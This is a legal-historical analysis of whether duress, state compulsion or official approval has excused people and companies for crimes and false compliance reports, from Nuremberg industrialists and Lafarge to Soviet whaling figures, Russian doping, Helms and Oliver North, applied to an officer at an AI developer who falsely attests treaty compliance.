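Erdemović pleaded guilty in 1996, and the judges sentenced him to ten years for a crime against humanity. They found that he had not proved enough about the threat to escape responsibility. On appeal, the tribunal decided that he had not properly understood his plea and sent the case back. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead. By then the tribunal had ruled that duress could never excuse him, but prosecutors now accepted that he would probably have died if he had refused, and in March 1998 the judges gave him five years. That is a remarkably short sentence for killing about 70 people, though the threat explains only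 part of the reduction. He was also young and remorseful, and had given investigators valuable evidence about the massacre when they had little.

When sentencing, ICC judges must consider, as appropriate, circumstances that fall short of a full defence, "such as substantially diminished mental capacity or duress" (Rule 145(2)(a)(i)). The accused needs to prove such a circumstance only on the balance of probabilities. But *The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2022) records that the judges who sentenced Ongwen still required a real threat of death or serious bodily harm. On their reading, duress could reduce the sentence of someone who faced such a threat but reacted unreasonably, or who intended to cause a greater harm than the one they sought to avoid. They found that Ongwen had faced no such threat, so they did not reduce his sentence for duress. His lawyers did not challenge this interpretation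 on appeal, and the appeals judges did not rule on it.

On that reading, an officer who signed under a death threat but ignored a safe chance to report it could ask for mitigation. An officer who signed for fear of dismissal could not rely on duress, even to reduce the sentence. Other arguments for a lower sentence would remain, because the rule's list of mitigating circumstances is open-ended and the Statute requires judges to consider the convicted person's individual circumstances. Judges could probably take into account pressure from an employer or a government, or an order that did not meet the conditions of Article 33.

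The judges thought Ongwen's crimes were grave enough for life imprisonment, which the victims' lawyers had requested, but they gave him 25 years because of his abduction and childhood among the rebels. Prosecutors had themselves proposed cutting the sentence by about a third on those grounds. One appeals judge, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, thought his upbringing deserved more weight.

Kenny criticises the trial judges in Ongwen for not explaining why Ongwen's childhood mattered to his sentence. They may have reduced the sentence because he had suffered, because the suffering had helped to make him a criminal, or for both reasons. In earlier cases, international judges had refused to accept personal history as a reason for a lighter sentence when the convicted person could have chosen differently, and the judges in Ongwen also found that he had made his own choices. A signer who asked for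 leniency because of years of state pressure, without a specific threat, could cite Ongwen but could not predict how much it would help.

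## Have companies and their executives escaped liability by pleading state compulsion?

In December 1947 a US tribunal at Nuremberg cleared four executives of using slave labour because it accepted that the Nazi state had given them no safe way to refuse it. They worked for the coal and steel magnate Friedrich Flick, and the ruling is still the best precedent for a compliance officer who signs a false attestation under government pressure, though other judges narrowed it within months. Since then, companies have pleaded state compulsion most successfully in US civil suits over price-fixing, but the doctrine used in those suits probably would not cover a lie told to other governments.

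### What the industrialists pleaded

Three US tribunals tried Flick and five colleagues, 23 executives of the chemical company IG Farben, and Alfried Krupp and 11 others from the Krupp steel and arms firm. Control Council Law No. 10, the occupying powers' statute for these trials, followed the Nuremberg Charter in accepting orders only as a reason to reduce punishment. The Flick prosecutors argued that businessmen could not use even that rule, because nobody had given them military-style orders. The industrialists relied mainly on necessity, the tribunals' name for what is now usually called duress.

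The German industrialists tried after the war made much the same plea of state compulsion in each trial. The government set every plant's production quota and controlled hiring. As German men left for the army, it replaced them with foreign conscripts, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. An employer who broke the labour regulations faced heavy penalties, "including commitment to concentration camps and even death", as the Nuernberg Military Tribunal put it. The IG Farben defendants said that people under such pressure could not have the intent that every crime requires.

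The judges accepted that the regime was brutal. Those in the IG Farben case found credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of one of the company's leaders. But the tribunals disagreed about whether fear of the regime had caused the defendants to act as they did.

### Why four of Flick's executives succeeded

A Flick manager who needed workers applied to the labour office, which sent whomever it had. The army and the SS ran the prisoners' camps, which managers could visit only with their permission. The authorities treated obstruction of the war economy as sabotage and sometimes punished it with death. *The Flick Trial*, a report by the UN War Crimes Commission, records that prosecutors conceded the defendants had good reason to fear drastic action if they refused to take part.

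The judges took their test from an American textbook on criminal law. The accused must have acted to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, with no other adequate means of escape, and the act must not have been disproportionate to that evil. The judges held that the statute's rule on orders did not remove this defence. They wrote that a court that ignored it might be accused of "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice".

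Prosecutors argued that the defence required a clear and present danger. The judges held that the secret police were always present and ready to punish anyone who got in the way, so Otto Steinbrinck, Odilo Burkart, Konrad Kaletsch and Hermann Terberger did not have to show that anyone had threatened them personally. This reasoning is closer to Judge Mindua's view of duress in Al Hassan than to the stricter rule the ICC has followed.

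The executives had also signed or initialled reports about the forced workers. The judges found that the regulations required most of this paperwork, and did not count it against the four. This is the closest these trials came to the case of a compliance officer who signs a false report, although the charge was using forced workers, not lying about them.

Flick himself and Bernhard Weiss lost the defence because of one episode. Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger production quota for a railway-car factory and helped obtain Russian prisoners of war to meet it. The judges acknowledged that the government expected every plant to produce as much as it could. But this plan had come from the company's managers, who admitted they wanted to keep the plant near full capacity.

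Other evidence in the case makes the four acquittals look generous. Flick's managers in Lorraine disobeyed the German army's orders to destroy a steel plant as the Allies approached, and Steinbrinck left the mines he supervised in working order despite similar instructions. Flick knew in advance of the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler and sheltered one of the conspirators, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal considered when it set his sentence. Ignoring a retreating army was probably safer than refusing forced workers in 1942, but hiding a conspirator was extremely dangerous.

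The judges wanted stronger proof of compulsion for the money that Flick and Steinbrinck gave to the SS leader Heinrich Himmler through the Circle of Friends, a group of businessmen. Flick described his membership as a kind of insurance. The judges found no evidence of compulsion, and noted that some less prominent members had left and were still alive. For the slave-labour charge, they relied on the general terror and on examples of severe punishment, without asking what had happened to other industrialists who turned workers away.

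### IG Farben and the test of initiative

In July 1948, the IG Farben judges went further than the Flick tribunal on the law. They read the main Nuremberg judgment's words about moral choice to mean that an order is "a complete defense" when it leaves the recipient no moral choice but to comply. Jean Spiropoulos rejected that reading in the International Law Commission two years later.

They also drew on a French tribunal's judgment, issued a month earlier, against the steelmaker Hermann Röchling. Röchling had pressed Berlin to conscript young Belgians, which would have produced about 200,000 workers, and had asked for Russians aged about 16. The French judges convicted two of his plant directors, who had set up a court with the Gestapo to punish forced workers. They acquitted two other men because the evidence did not show that either had taken any initiative in the slave-labour programme.

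From Flick and Röchling the IG Farben judges derived a general rule, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal set out in its judgment. A government order or law supports a plea of necessity only if it deprives the person of a moral choice. The plea fails if the person:

- was responsible for the existence or execution of the order;
- did more than the order required; or
- acted on their own initiative.

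"Execution" plausibly means taking charge of putting the order into effect, for example by enforcing it on others as an official. It cannot mean simply obeying the order, because then nobody could use the defence.

IG Farben's rubber and fuel plant at Auschwitz did not meet this test. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948) describes it as a wholly private project. The government wanted another rubber plant but did not force the company to choose that site, and the company's planners had counted on labour from the concentration camp from the start. The camp's commandant, Rudolf Höss, was reluctant to send prisoners to the building site because he wanted them to work inside the camp. IG Farben later paid for a separate camp, Monowitz, to house the prisoners who worked at the plant. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS sent them to the gas chambers.

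The judges also had a letter written in January 1944 by Carl Krauch, who was the government's commissioner for chemical production as well as an IG Farben executive. Defending his office in a dispute about who should allocate labour, Krauch praised the initiative his staff had shown in obtaining workers and asked that nobody repress it. The letter made it hard for him to deny that initiative in 1948.

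The tribunal convicted only Krauch, Fritz ter Meer, Otto Ambros, Heinrich Bütefisch and Walter Dürrfeld on the slave-labour charge. It convicted eight more defendants of plundering property in occupied countries and acquitted ten on all charges.

Under this rule, a compliance officer's defence for a false attestation would depend on what the officer did besides signing it. An officer who reluctantly signed the ministry's text might keep the defence. One who suggested a lower compute figure than the ministry had asked for, or offered to alter the training logs, would have gone beyond the order. A chief executive who had lobbied for the secret training run would struggle to describe the resulting order as imposed by the government.

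### Judge Hebert's disagreement

Paul Hebert, one of the IG Farben judges, thought his colleagues had been too lenient with most of the defendants. He would have convicted 20 of the 23 on the slave-labour charge.

One of his objections was that, under the statute, government compulsion could only reduce a sentence, so recognising necessity as a defence contradicted it. The Flick judges had avoided this conflict by treating the threat separately from the order, which is the more defensible reading.

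In his dissent, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal published with the judgment, Hebert found no substantial evidence that any IG Farben defendant had opposed the use of forced labour. The company largely set its own production quotas, because its planners were closely involved in the government's war production. The executives would have preferred German workers, but he thought this irrelevant, since a person who would rather not commit a crime can still choose to commit it. One defendant had testified that the company did not object because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer".

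The majority asked whether an executive had taken the initiative, so someone who passively accepted forced workers could be acquitted. Hebert instead asked whether the executive would have refused if he had been free to, and concluded that none would have. His question is a better test of whether fear caused the crime, but it is harder to answer because it depends on what someone would have done in a country without the Gestapo. A compliance officer who feared the ministry and also wanted to protect the company's government contracts might pass the majority's test and fail Hebert's.

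### Why the Krupp tribunal rejected the plea

The Krupp judges examined necessity the most thoroughly, and in some respects their approach favoured the defendants. The defendants needed only to raise a reasonable doubt about whether they had been compelled. The judges were also willing to consider the danger as each man honestly saw it, a more lenient test than the ICC's in Ongwen.

But the pressure had to make the accused do something he would not otherwise have done. If he wanted the same thing as the officials who gave the order, the defence of necessity failed. *The Krupp Trial*, another UN War Crimes Commission report, describes the evidence that convinced the judges of the firm's "ardent desire to employ forced labour". They distinguished the case of Flick's four executives because those men had not wanted forced labour.

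The judges also asked what would have happened to the defendants if they had refused. In all likelihood Alfried Krupp would have lost his plant and the others their posts. A document submitted by the defence showed that the German high command dismissed a general, Thoenissen, after he refused to deport French workers. His case does not prove that a businessman would have been equally safe, but Krupp was the country's most famous arms maker, and its executives had influential friends. The judges reasoned that even if the regime had sent the defendants to a concentration camp, they would have been no worse off than the thousands of workers they exposed every day to hunger and air raids.

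The Nuernberg Military Tribunal then pointed out "a flat contradiction" in the defence. The executives said that they had to obey the state's directives or suffer grievous injury, but also that they had ignored directives, and even defied the Gestapo, to help the workers. For example, the Gestapo ordered the firm to interfere with the pregnancies of women from eastern Europe. A company doctor did not want to comply but was afraid to refuse without the support of the firm's officials, which the defence claimed they gave him completely.

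The contradiction is damaging but not conclusive. A frightened person may take a risk over one order and not another, especially if the first refusal is easier to hide. A compliance officer could face the same difficulty. Evidence that they had argued with the ministry, or secretly kept a copy of the true training logs, would help show that they did not share its aims, but a prosecutor would use it to argue that they had been able to resist.

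The Krupp judges also rejected official approval as a defence. Krupp, a firm that prosecutors accused of having earlier evaded the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, had taken machinery and factories from occupied countries. The judges held that support from government agencies did not excuse these seizures, because encouragement from other wrongdoers is not a defence. Some defendants claimed that the French government at Vichy had agreed to let prisoners of war make weapons. The judges found no credible evidence of an agreement and no reliable evidence that any defendant had known of one or relied on it. A signer who claims that the government secretly authorised a false attestation can expect to be asked whether the authorisation existed and whether they knew of it and relied on it.

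### Sentences and clemency

The main Nuremberg tribunal had sentenced Fritz Sauckel, who ran the forced-labour programme, to death. The industrialists who used the workers received much less:

- Flick received seven years, for slave labour, plunder and supporting the SS, and Weiss two and a half. Steinbrinck received five years for his connection with the SS, although his plea of necessity had succeeded on slave labour.
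- The five IG Farben executives convicted over slave labour received between six and eight years.
- Krupp received 12 years and lost his property. Ten of his colleagues received between almost three years and 12.
- Röchling received seven years, which a French appeals court raised to ten in 1949.

Most of the convicted industrialists did not serve their full terms. The historian Guillaume Mouralis told Justice Info that the Allies pardoned or amnestied most of them in the early 1950s, and that most returned to their old jobs. The Allies wanted West Germany to rebuild its economy and side with them in the Cold War. Flick left prison in 1950. In 1951 John McCloy, the US High Commissioner, freed Krupp and returned his property. In 1956 Ter Meer, who had helped plan IG Farben's Auschwitz plant, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of the company's successors.

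Clemency left the legal rulings intact but weakens their deterrent effect. The executives of a leading AI developer would probably be valuable to any government that replaced the one that cheated, so they might reasonably expect even a long sentence to be cut short.

### Lafarge and the French state

The Allies prosecuted industrialists but not their companies. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted both a company and its executives. The defendants had blamed their own government as well as armed groups.

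The French cement maker Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 its Syrian subsidiary paid about €5.6 million to Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham, partly so that trucks and staff could pass through their territory. The court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of financing terrorism.

Some defendants said that the groups had extorted the money, but the judges replied that the company's many emails showed no extortion. According to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), they found that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the factory when it learned of the groups' demands. Lafarge had also gained from the arrangement, including an advantage over Turkish competitors. The judges' reasoning resembles that in the Krupp case, since they treated a company that profited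 from its supposed oppressors as a willing partner.

The defendants also pointed to the influence of the French intelligence services, but the court rejected this argument. According to the court's summary, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026), the investigation and trial had established with certainty that nobody asked Lafarge to stay in Syria to serve French intelligence or diplomacy. The court also found the argument "inopérant", meaning it would not have changed the result even if the facts had supported it.

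The second reason weakens the defence of a signer whose government merely encouraged the lie. But the court had already found that the French state made no such request, so it did not have to decide the effect of a real order backed by threats. Encouragement from an intelligence service is also far weaker than the compulsion the Flick tribunal accepted.

Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison, and his deputy, Christian Herrault, five. Lafarge received the maximum fine of €1.125 million, and the court ordered it and four former executives to pay another €4.57 million for breaching sanctions. The company and all eight individuals have appealed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026), so the ruling on state influence is not final. In May an appeals court released Lafont and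 Herrault under supervision until the new trial (*Cour d'appel de Paris*, 2026).

### Foreign sovereign compulsion

US courts have a separate doctrine, foreign sovereign compulsion, that can excuse a company from liability under American law for conduct that another state's law required on that state's territory. It developed mainly in antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices or jointly boycott a customer. Unlike duress, it does not require a threat of death or injury. Its main purpose is to avoid punishing a company for what is really a foreign government's act.

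The leading case is *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970). Interamerican wanted Venezuelan crude oil for a refinery in New Jersey and brought an antitrust suit against several oil companies that refused to supply it. The companies answered that the Venezuelan authorities had forbidden the sales. A federal judge in Delaware ruled for them, holding that real compulsion was a complete defence because a company operating in Venezuela had to obey the government there, so its refusal to sell was in effect the government's own act.

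Interamerican objected that the order was invalid under Venezuelan law. The judge declined to rule on this, because US courts generally do not review the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. He did consider whether the companies had arranged the order themselves, and found no evidence that they had. Under the similar IG Farben rule, nobody can plead necessity because of an order they were responsible for.

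Other cases show how much pressure the defence requires. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the Canadian government had made a Union Carbide subsidiary its wartime purchasing agent for the metal vanadium. Union Carbide was accused of using that position to shut out a competitor, and the Supreme Court refused to excuse it because Canadian law had not required the exclusion. In *Mannington Mills v. Congoleum* (1979), an appeals court said that a foreign government's approval was not enough, and that a company could not use the defence if it could legitimately have refused.

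The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission apply similar limits when deciding whether to bring antitrust cases. Under their 2017 guidelines, the company must have faced severe penalties for refusing, and the foreign government must have acted as a government, not as a business. Normally, the company must also have been able to carry out the conduct entirely within that government's territory.

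### How far must a court believe a government about its own law?

A foreign government can make the defence much stronger by telling the court that it ordered the conduct. In the litigation over Chinese vitamin C, courts had to decide how much weight to give such a statement.

In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing the price and limiting the supply of vitamin C exports. The manufacturers did not deny coordinating, and China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief stating that its regulations had required it. The trial judge was not convinced, partly because some documents described the coordination as voluntary and because China had told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports in 2002. In 2013 a jury found against the manufacturers, and the judge ordered them to pay about $147 million.

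In 2016 a federal appeals court reversed the judgment. It held that US judges must accept a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law when that government appears in court. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in 2018. Judges must give the government's account "respectful consideration", but they need not accept it. They should consider how clear and well supported the account is, why the government offered it, which official or body is speaking, how transparent the country's legal system is, and whether the account matches the government's earlier statements.

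The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled for the manufacturers again in 2021, by two votes to one. The majority examined the Chinese regulations itself and concluded that they required price-fixing. It dismissed the case on the ground of international comity, the respect that courts give to another country's laws and interests, so it did not need to decide whether foreign sovereign compulsion applied. The manufacturers won after 16 years, but the 2018 ruling matters more to a signer because it allows a judge to disbelieve a ministry that claims its order was binding law.

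### Would the doctrine cover a false attestation?

If the compliance officer's company argued in a US court that its home government had ordered the false attestation, it would need the court to extend the doctrine well beyond the facts of the oil and vitamin C cases.

The defence's territorial limit is one obstacle. The officer may sign the false compliance statement in the home country, but it is meant to deceive people elsewhere. If the company files it with a US agency, part of the conduct takes place in the United States. If the company sends it to a treaty body in Vienna, the home government has used its power over the officer to mislead an institution outside its territory. A court could stretch the doctrine, since a refusal to sell oil from Venezuela also affected a buyer abroad, but in that case the Venezuelan government was controlling its own exports.

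In *Mannington Mills*, Congoleum, a flooring company, had allegedly obtained foreign patents by deceiving the patent offices. The appeals court held that the foreign governments' decisions to grant the patents did not amount to compulsion. But those governments were the alleged victims of the lies and had not ordered them, so the case does not settle whether compulsion is a defence when a government demands a false statement.

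Secrecy would probably be the greater practical problem. The Chinese ministry could openly defend a price-fixing rule, but a government that had ordered a false attestation could support the company only by admitting that it had broken the treaty. If the government denied the order, the company would have little chance of proving compulsion. Even if the government admitted it, a judge applying the 2018 ruling could compare that admission with the government's earlier assurances to the treaty's members and with any national law that made false attestations a crime.

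Comity would also be a weak argument. It depends on respect for a foreign government's legitimate interests, and a government that has promised other states accurate attestations has little legitimate interest in secretly requiring false ones.

It is also uncertain how much the doctrine would help an individual facing criminal charges. In 2001 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to dismiss charges against executives of Bro-Tech, a Pennsylvania company accused of illegally selling water-treatment chemicals to Cuba. The executives relied on Canadian and European laws that forbade companies to comply with the US embargo. The judge reasoned that those laws did not force anyone to trade with Cuba. A company officer whose home government had expressly ordered them to lie would have better evidence of compulsion, but would still be asking the court to apply a doctrine designed for business regulation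 to a deliberate deception.

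## What has happened to people who lied about compliance for their government?

No court seems to have ruled on whether an order excuses someone for falsifying a treaty declaration. Governments that ordered such lies had no reason to punish the people who told them, and the treaties rarely gave anyone else the power to do so. Officials who lied to their own country's institutions have faced trial more often, and US courts have ruled in some of those cases on how far official approval can serve as a defence.

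### German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's armed forces and arms industry after the First World War, and Allied inspectors checked compliance. Gustav Krupp, who ran the family's steel and arms firm, later boasted that "even the Allied snooping commissions were duped". Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants* reproduces the article containing this boast, which he wrote for the company magazine in March 1942. In it, he recalled that the firm had turned to padlocks, milk cans and cash registers to survive as an arms maker "even if in camouflaged form".

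The German state took part in the deception. A Krupp official wrote in 1936 that the firm had designed new guns throughout the postwar years and won prizes for almost every type in the War Ministry's competitions. Another wrote that the firm had made tanks since 1928. Nothing in this evidence suggests that anyone threatened Krupp himself, who called it an honour to run an arms factory. He could hardly have pleaded duress, so his best argument would have been that the government approved.

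Gustav Krupp never had to make that argument, because the main Nuremberg tribunal found him too ill to stand trial in November 1945 and removed him from the case. Prosecutors never presented their brief against him, and he died in 1950. In the later forced-labour trial of his son Alfried and the firm's managers, prosecutors also charged crimes against peace, but the judges dismissed those counts. One judge explained, in an opinion published by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, that the firm had adopted its rearmament policy before any of the defendants held a policymaking post. He thought the evidence against some of them was "extraordinarily strong" but gave them the benefit of "a very slight doubt".

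Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy from 1928 to 1943, did stand trial. In 1934 Hitler told him to keep secret the construction of submarines and of warships above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Germany later agreed to give Britain details of its building programme, and the Nuremberg judges found that it had falsified the displacement figures for its largest ships by 20 per cent. Those figures are the closest thing in the judgment to a false declaration of compliance.

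Raeder called the breaches of Versailles "a matter of honor for every man" and said most were minor, according to the judgment's section on him, *Raeder*. He did not blame Hitler for them. The judges sentenced him to life imprisonment for conspiracy, crimes against peace and war crimes, and he left prison in 1955. They treated the treaty violations as evidence that Germany was preparing for war, not as crimes in themselves, so the judgment did not settle whether an officer who only falsified a ship's tonnage would have been guilty of a crime.

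### Soviet whaling figures

The Soviet Union signed an international whaling convention in 1946 and began a huge campaign of illegal whaling two years later. Its fleets killed protected species and exceeded quotas, while the government sent false catch figures abroad. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov revealed this to 1,500 scientists at a conference in 1993, according to the introduction to Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*.

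*Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) compares the official catch figures with the real ones. Over 40 years in the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 185,778 whales but killed at least 338,336, omitting about 45 per cent of the catch. It also killed at least 30,000 illegally in the North Pacific. The paper estimates the worldwide illegal catch at about 180,000. Illegal catches continued after international observers joined the factory fleets in 1972.

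The orders came through the fisheries ministry, which set production targets for the fleets. Officials had their jobs to protect, and according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, the slaughter lacked the usual profit motive for environmental crime. When scientists warned the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, he reportedly replied that their grandchildren could not remove him from his job.

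Alfred Berzin, a scientist who studied the catches, condemned the whaling in internal reports, and the authorities stamped them all secret. He wrote that the scientists had no power to do more, and that he never thought of publishing what he had promised to keep secret. His account suggests that he obeyed partly from a sense of duty, which would not support a plea of duress.

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for the false figures. The convention leaves punishment to the government responsible for the ship or person, and the Soviet government was not going to prosecute captains for meeting targets it had set. By the time Yablokov spoke, the Soviet Union no longer existed. Some of the people who knew about the fraud were scientists whose hidden records could correct the figures, and the threat of a trial might have kept them quiet.

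### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

Russia ratified UNESCO's convention against doping in sport in 2006, which commits governments to the principles of the World Anti-Doping Code. Under the Code, accredited laboratories test athletes' samples and report the results. A laboratory director who reports a clean result is in much the same position as someone who signs an attestation, because other countries rely on a named expert's word about something they cannot easily check.

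Grigory Rodchenkov ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory until 2015. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), reported in 2016 that the laboratory sent positive findings to the sports ministry before recording them. The deputy minister, Yuri Nagornykh, decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported their samples as negative. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, members of the security service helped replace athletes' urine with clean samples.

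McLaren found that the staff had to follow the ministry's instructions to keep their jobs. Rodchenkov had also come under criminal investigation over banned drugs in 2011 but returned to the laboratory, which may have given the authorities leverage over him. Neither kind of pressure would likely amount to duress.

Rodchenkov fled to the United States in late 2015 and described the scheme publicly the following year. A Russian court then ordered his arrest in his absence for abuse of office. In January 2019 WADA obtained a copy of the laboratory's database, and its investigators found that someone had deleted and altered results before the handover. Someone had also planted false messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

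The main penalties fell on Russian sport. In 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport barred Russia from competing under its own name and flag at major events for two years, half as long as WADA had wanted. The International Olympic Committee banned Nagornykh and the former sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, from the Olympics for life, but Mutko won his appeal. No official is known to have gone to prison for the false laboratory reports.

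The UNESCO convention does not require states to criminalize false test reports, and sports bodies cannot imprison anyone. Russia also controlled most of the evidence and witnesses. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law named after Rodchenkov that lets American prosecutors charge people abroad with doping conspiracies at major international competitions. It was passed too late to apply to the Moscow scheme, but it shows that one country can claim jurisdiction over such conduct without waiting for the offender's government to act.

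### Richard Helms and the duty of secrecy

Richard Helms, who had recently left his post as director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February and March 1973 as it considered his nomination as ambassador to Iran. In 1970 the CIA had paid for propaganda against Salvador Allende and financed his opponents to try to keep him from becoming president of Chile. Time's *Helms Makes a Deal* records that a White House committee had approved these operations, but Helms testified that the CIA had not tried to influence the election.

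Helms told the court in 1977 that he had sworn an oath to protect secrets and had not wanted to lie. "I found myself in a position of conflict," he said. He did not claim that anyone had threatened him. The White House had approved the operations in Chile, but the facts he admitted did not include an order to deceive the Senate.

Prosecutors could have charged Helms with two felony counts of perjury, each carrying up to five years in prison. His lawyer, Edward Bennett Williams, warned that a proper defence would require revealing national secrets. Helms instead pleaded no contest to two misdemeanours of failing to testify fully and accurately. Judge Barrington Parker fined him $2,000 and suspended a two-year prison sentence.

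Parker accepted the deal but rejected the secrecy argument. He said Helms had felt bound to protect the CIA and so to "dishonor your solemn oath to tell the truth", according to the Future of Freedom Foundation. Outside court, Williams said Helms, his client, would wear the conviction "like a badge of honor", Time reported. A conviction deters less if the signer's colleagues admire it.

In 1978 prosecutors in the same investigation charged two executives of the telephone company ITT, Edward Gerrity and Robert Berrellez, with six felonies each. The investigation concerned what senators had been told about ITT and the CIA in Chile. The government dropped both cases the next year because a trial might have exposed secrets. Senators had already begun to look for a remedy. In *Secrecy and Disclosure Subcommittee Hearings*, the chairman worried that defendants could use classified information to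 obstruct prosecutions, and he cited a newspaper editorial that called this a form of "blackmail". In 1980 Congress passed a law that lets judges decide before trial which secrets a defendant needs and whether a summary could replace them.

### Barker and the approval of a White House official

The authorisation defence is the plea that a competent official approved the act and the accused reasonably relied on the approval. It differs from superior orders because the official need not be the accused's superior. The leading US case concerns a burglary, but defendants have since raised the defence against many other charges, including obstructing Congress.

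In 1971 E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer working in the White House, recruited Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez to break into a psychiatrist's office for the file on Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. Both recruits had worked for the CIA, Barker under Hunt. Hunt told Barker that his organisation ranked above the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the CIA, and that the target might be a Soviet agent. Neither recruit received written instructions, but the CIA had never given them any either.

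A jury convicted them of conspiring to violate the psychiatrist's rights after the trial judge said that a mistake about the law was no excuse. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the convictions two to one, but the two judges in the majority disagreed on the reasons.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey would have allowed the defence if Barker and Martinez could show facts that justified relying on Hunt's apparent authority and a plausible legal theory under which he could have had it. He argued that citizens should feel free to help officials, who usually know the law better. Judge Robert Merhige required reliance on a statement of law from an official responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the relevant law, but he thought a jury could find that Hunt had passed on a White House view that the break-in was legal. Judge Harold Leventhal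 dissented because he thought the facts did not fit any established exception to the rule that a mistake of law is no defence.

John Ehrlichman, the White House aide who supervised Hunt's unit, lost his appeal the same day. He argued that national security justified the search, but could not show that the president or the attorney general had authorised it. Unlike the recruits, who could argue that they had trusted an official, he needed proof that someone with the necessary power had given permission.

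### How later courts narrowed Barker

*The President Told Me To* (Emmerich, 2025) traces the later cases, most of which have required that the official who approved the conduct had actual authority to do so. In one, cocaine smugglers said that a CIA agent had approved their work. The court rejected the defence because the CIA has no power to authorise breaches of the drug laws. In another, the court accepted that drug enforcement agents could have authorised an informant to join a smuggling conspiracy, but found no evidence that they had.

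In 2006, a different appeals court accepted that an informant could rely on an officer who "reasonably appeared" to have the power to approve her crimes, though it later played down that ruling in an unpublished decision. Even the more generous approach requires some evidence. Men convicted of smuggling arms to the Irish Republican Army said they had trusted a supposed CIA agent, whose main proof was a laminated card. An appeals court held that their defence would fail under Wilkey's test too.

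Several people charged over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, argued that Trump had authorised it. Judges rejected the defence mainly because he had not clearly approved the crimes. Emmerich thinks they should have held that no president has the power to authorise such an attack. She prefers the actual authority rule because it makes the defence depend on what power the law gave the official, not on how convincing the official seemed.

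Under that rule, a compliance officer would have to find a law that let the ministry approve a false attestation. A country that has made false attestation a crime is unlikely to have such a law, unless it has a secret exemption for the government. The argument for the defence is also weaker abroad. It seems unfair for a government to punish someone for following its orders, but a foreign government that received the false attestation never approved it.

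US law recognises a related defence, called entrapment by estoppel, which applies when an official wrongly told the accused that an act was legal. Emmerich explains that it works only if the accused did not know the act was unlawful, usually because the law was unclear. An officer might use it if officials had advised that several linked training runs did not count as one, but it would not help an officer who knew that the ministry wanted them to lie.

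### Oliver North's lies to Congress

The Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, although Congress had cut off aid to them. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, ran much of the operation. He drafted letters in which the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Congress in 1985 that North was not helping the Contras. In August 1986 North repeated the denial in person to members of the House intelligence committee.

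At trial North said his superiors had told him never to reveal the operation, and he felt like "a pawn in a chess game being played by giants". He knew it was wrong to lie to Congress but said he had never thought it was unlawful. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, the prosecutors' account, notes that he had no direct proof that President Ronald Reagan had approved any crime. His immediate superiors gave him a great deal of freedom and knew about some of the lies.

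The jury reached its verdict in May 1989:

| Count | Charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstructing Congress with the 1985 letters | Not guilty |
| 2, 3 and 4 | False statements in those letters | Not guilty |
| 5 | Obstructing Congress by lying in person in August 1986 | Not guilty |
| 6 | Obstructing Congress, or helping others to, in November 1986, partly with a false chronology of the arms sales | Guilty |
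| 7 | Obstructing the attorney general's inquiry | Not guilty |
| 8 | False statements to the attorney general | Not guilty |
| 9 | Destroying, altering and removing official documents | Guilty |
| 10 | Accepting a home security system as an illegal gratuity | Guilty |
| 11 | Spending the Contras' traveller's cheques on himself | Not guilty |
| 12 | Conspiring to misuse a tax-exempt charity to buy weapons | Not guilty |

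The jury acquitted North over the false letters to Congress that he had drafted. It did not have to explain its verdict, so nobody can be sure how much his superiors' orders influenced it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Juror Distaste for Higher-Ups Seen in Verdict* suggests that jurors resented those superiors' role. McFarlane, who had signed and sent the letters, pleaded guilty to four misdemeanours of withholding information from Congress.

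The judge, Gerhard Gesell, called North "a low-ranking subordinate" carrying out the plans of "a few cynical superiors". Prosecutors had asked for prison, but Gesell gave him a suspended three-year sentence, two years' probation, a $150,000 fine and 1,200 hours of community service.

### What the jury could make of North's orders

North wanted Gesell to tell the jury that reasonable, good-faith reliance on a superior's apparent approval was a complete defence. Gesell refused. He allowed jurors to consider authorisation only as evidence of North's intent, and only if:

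- a superior had specifically ordered him to do the unlawful act;
- he had no lawful way to carry out the order; and
- he reasonably believed that the order was legally proper.

Gesell added that authorisation required "clear, direct instructions to act at a given time in a given way". A general impression that superiors expected certain conduct was not enough.

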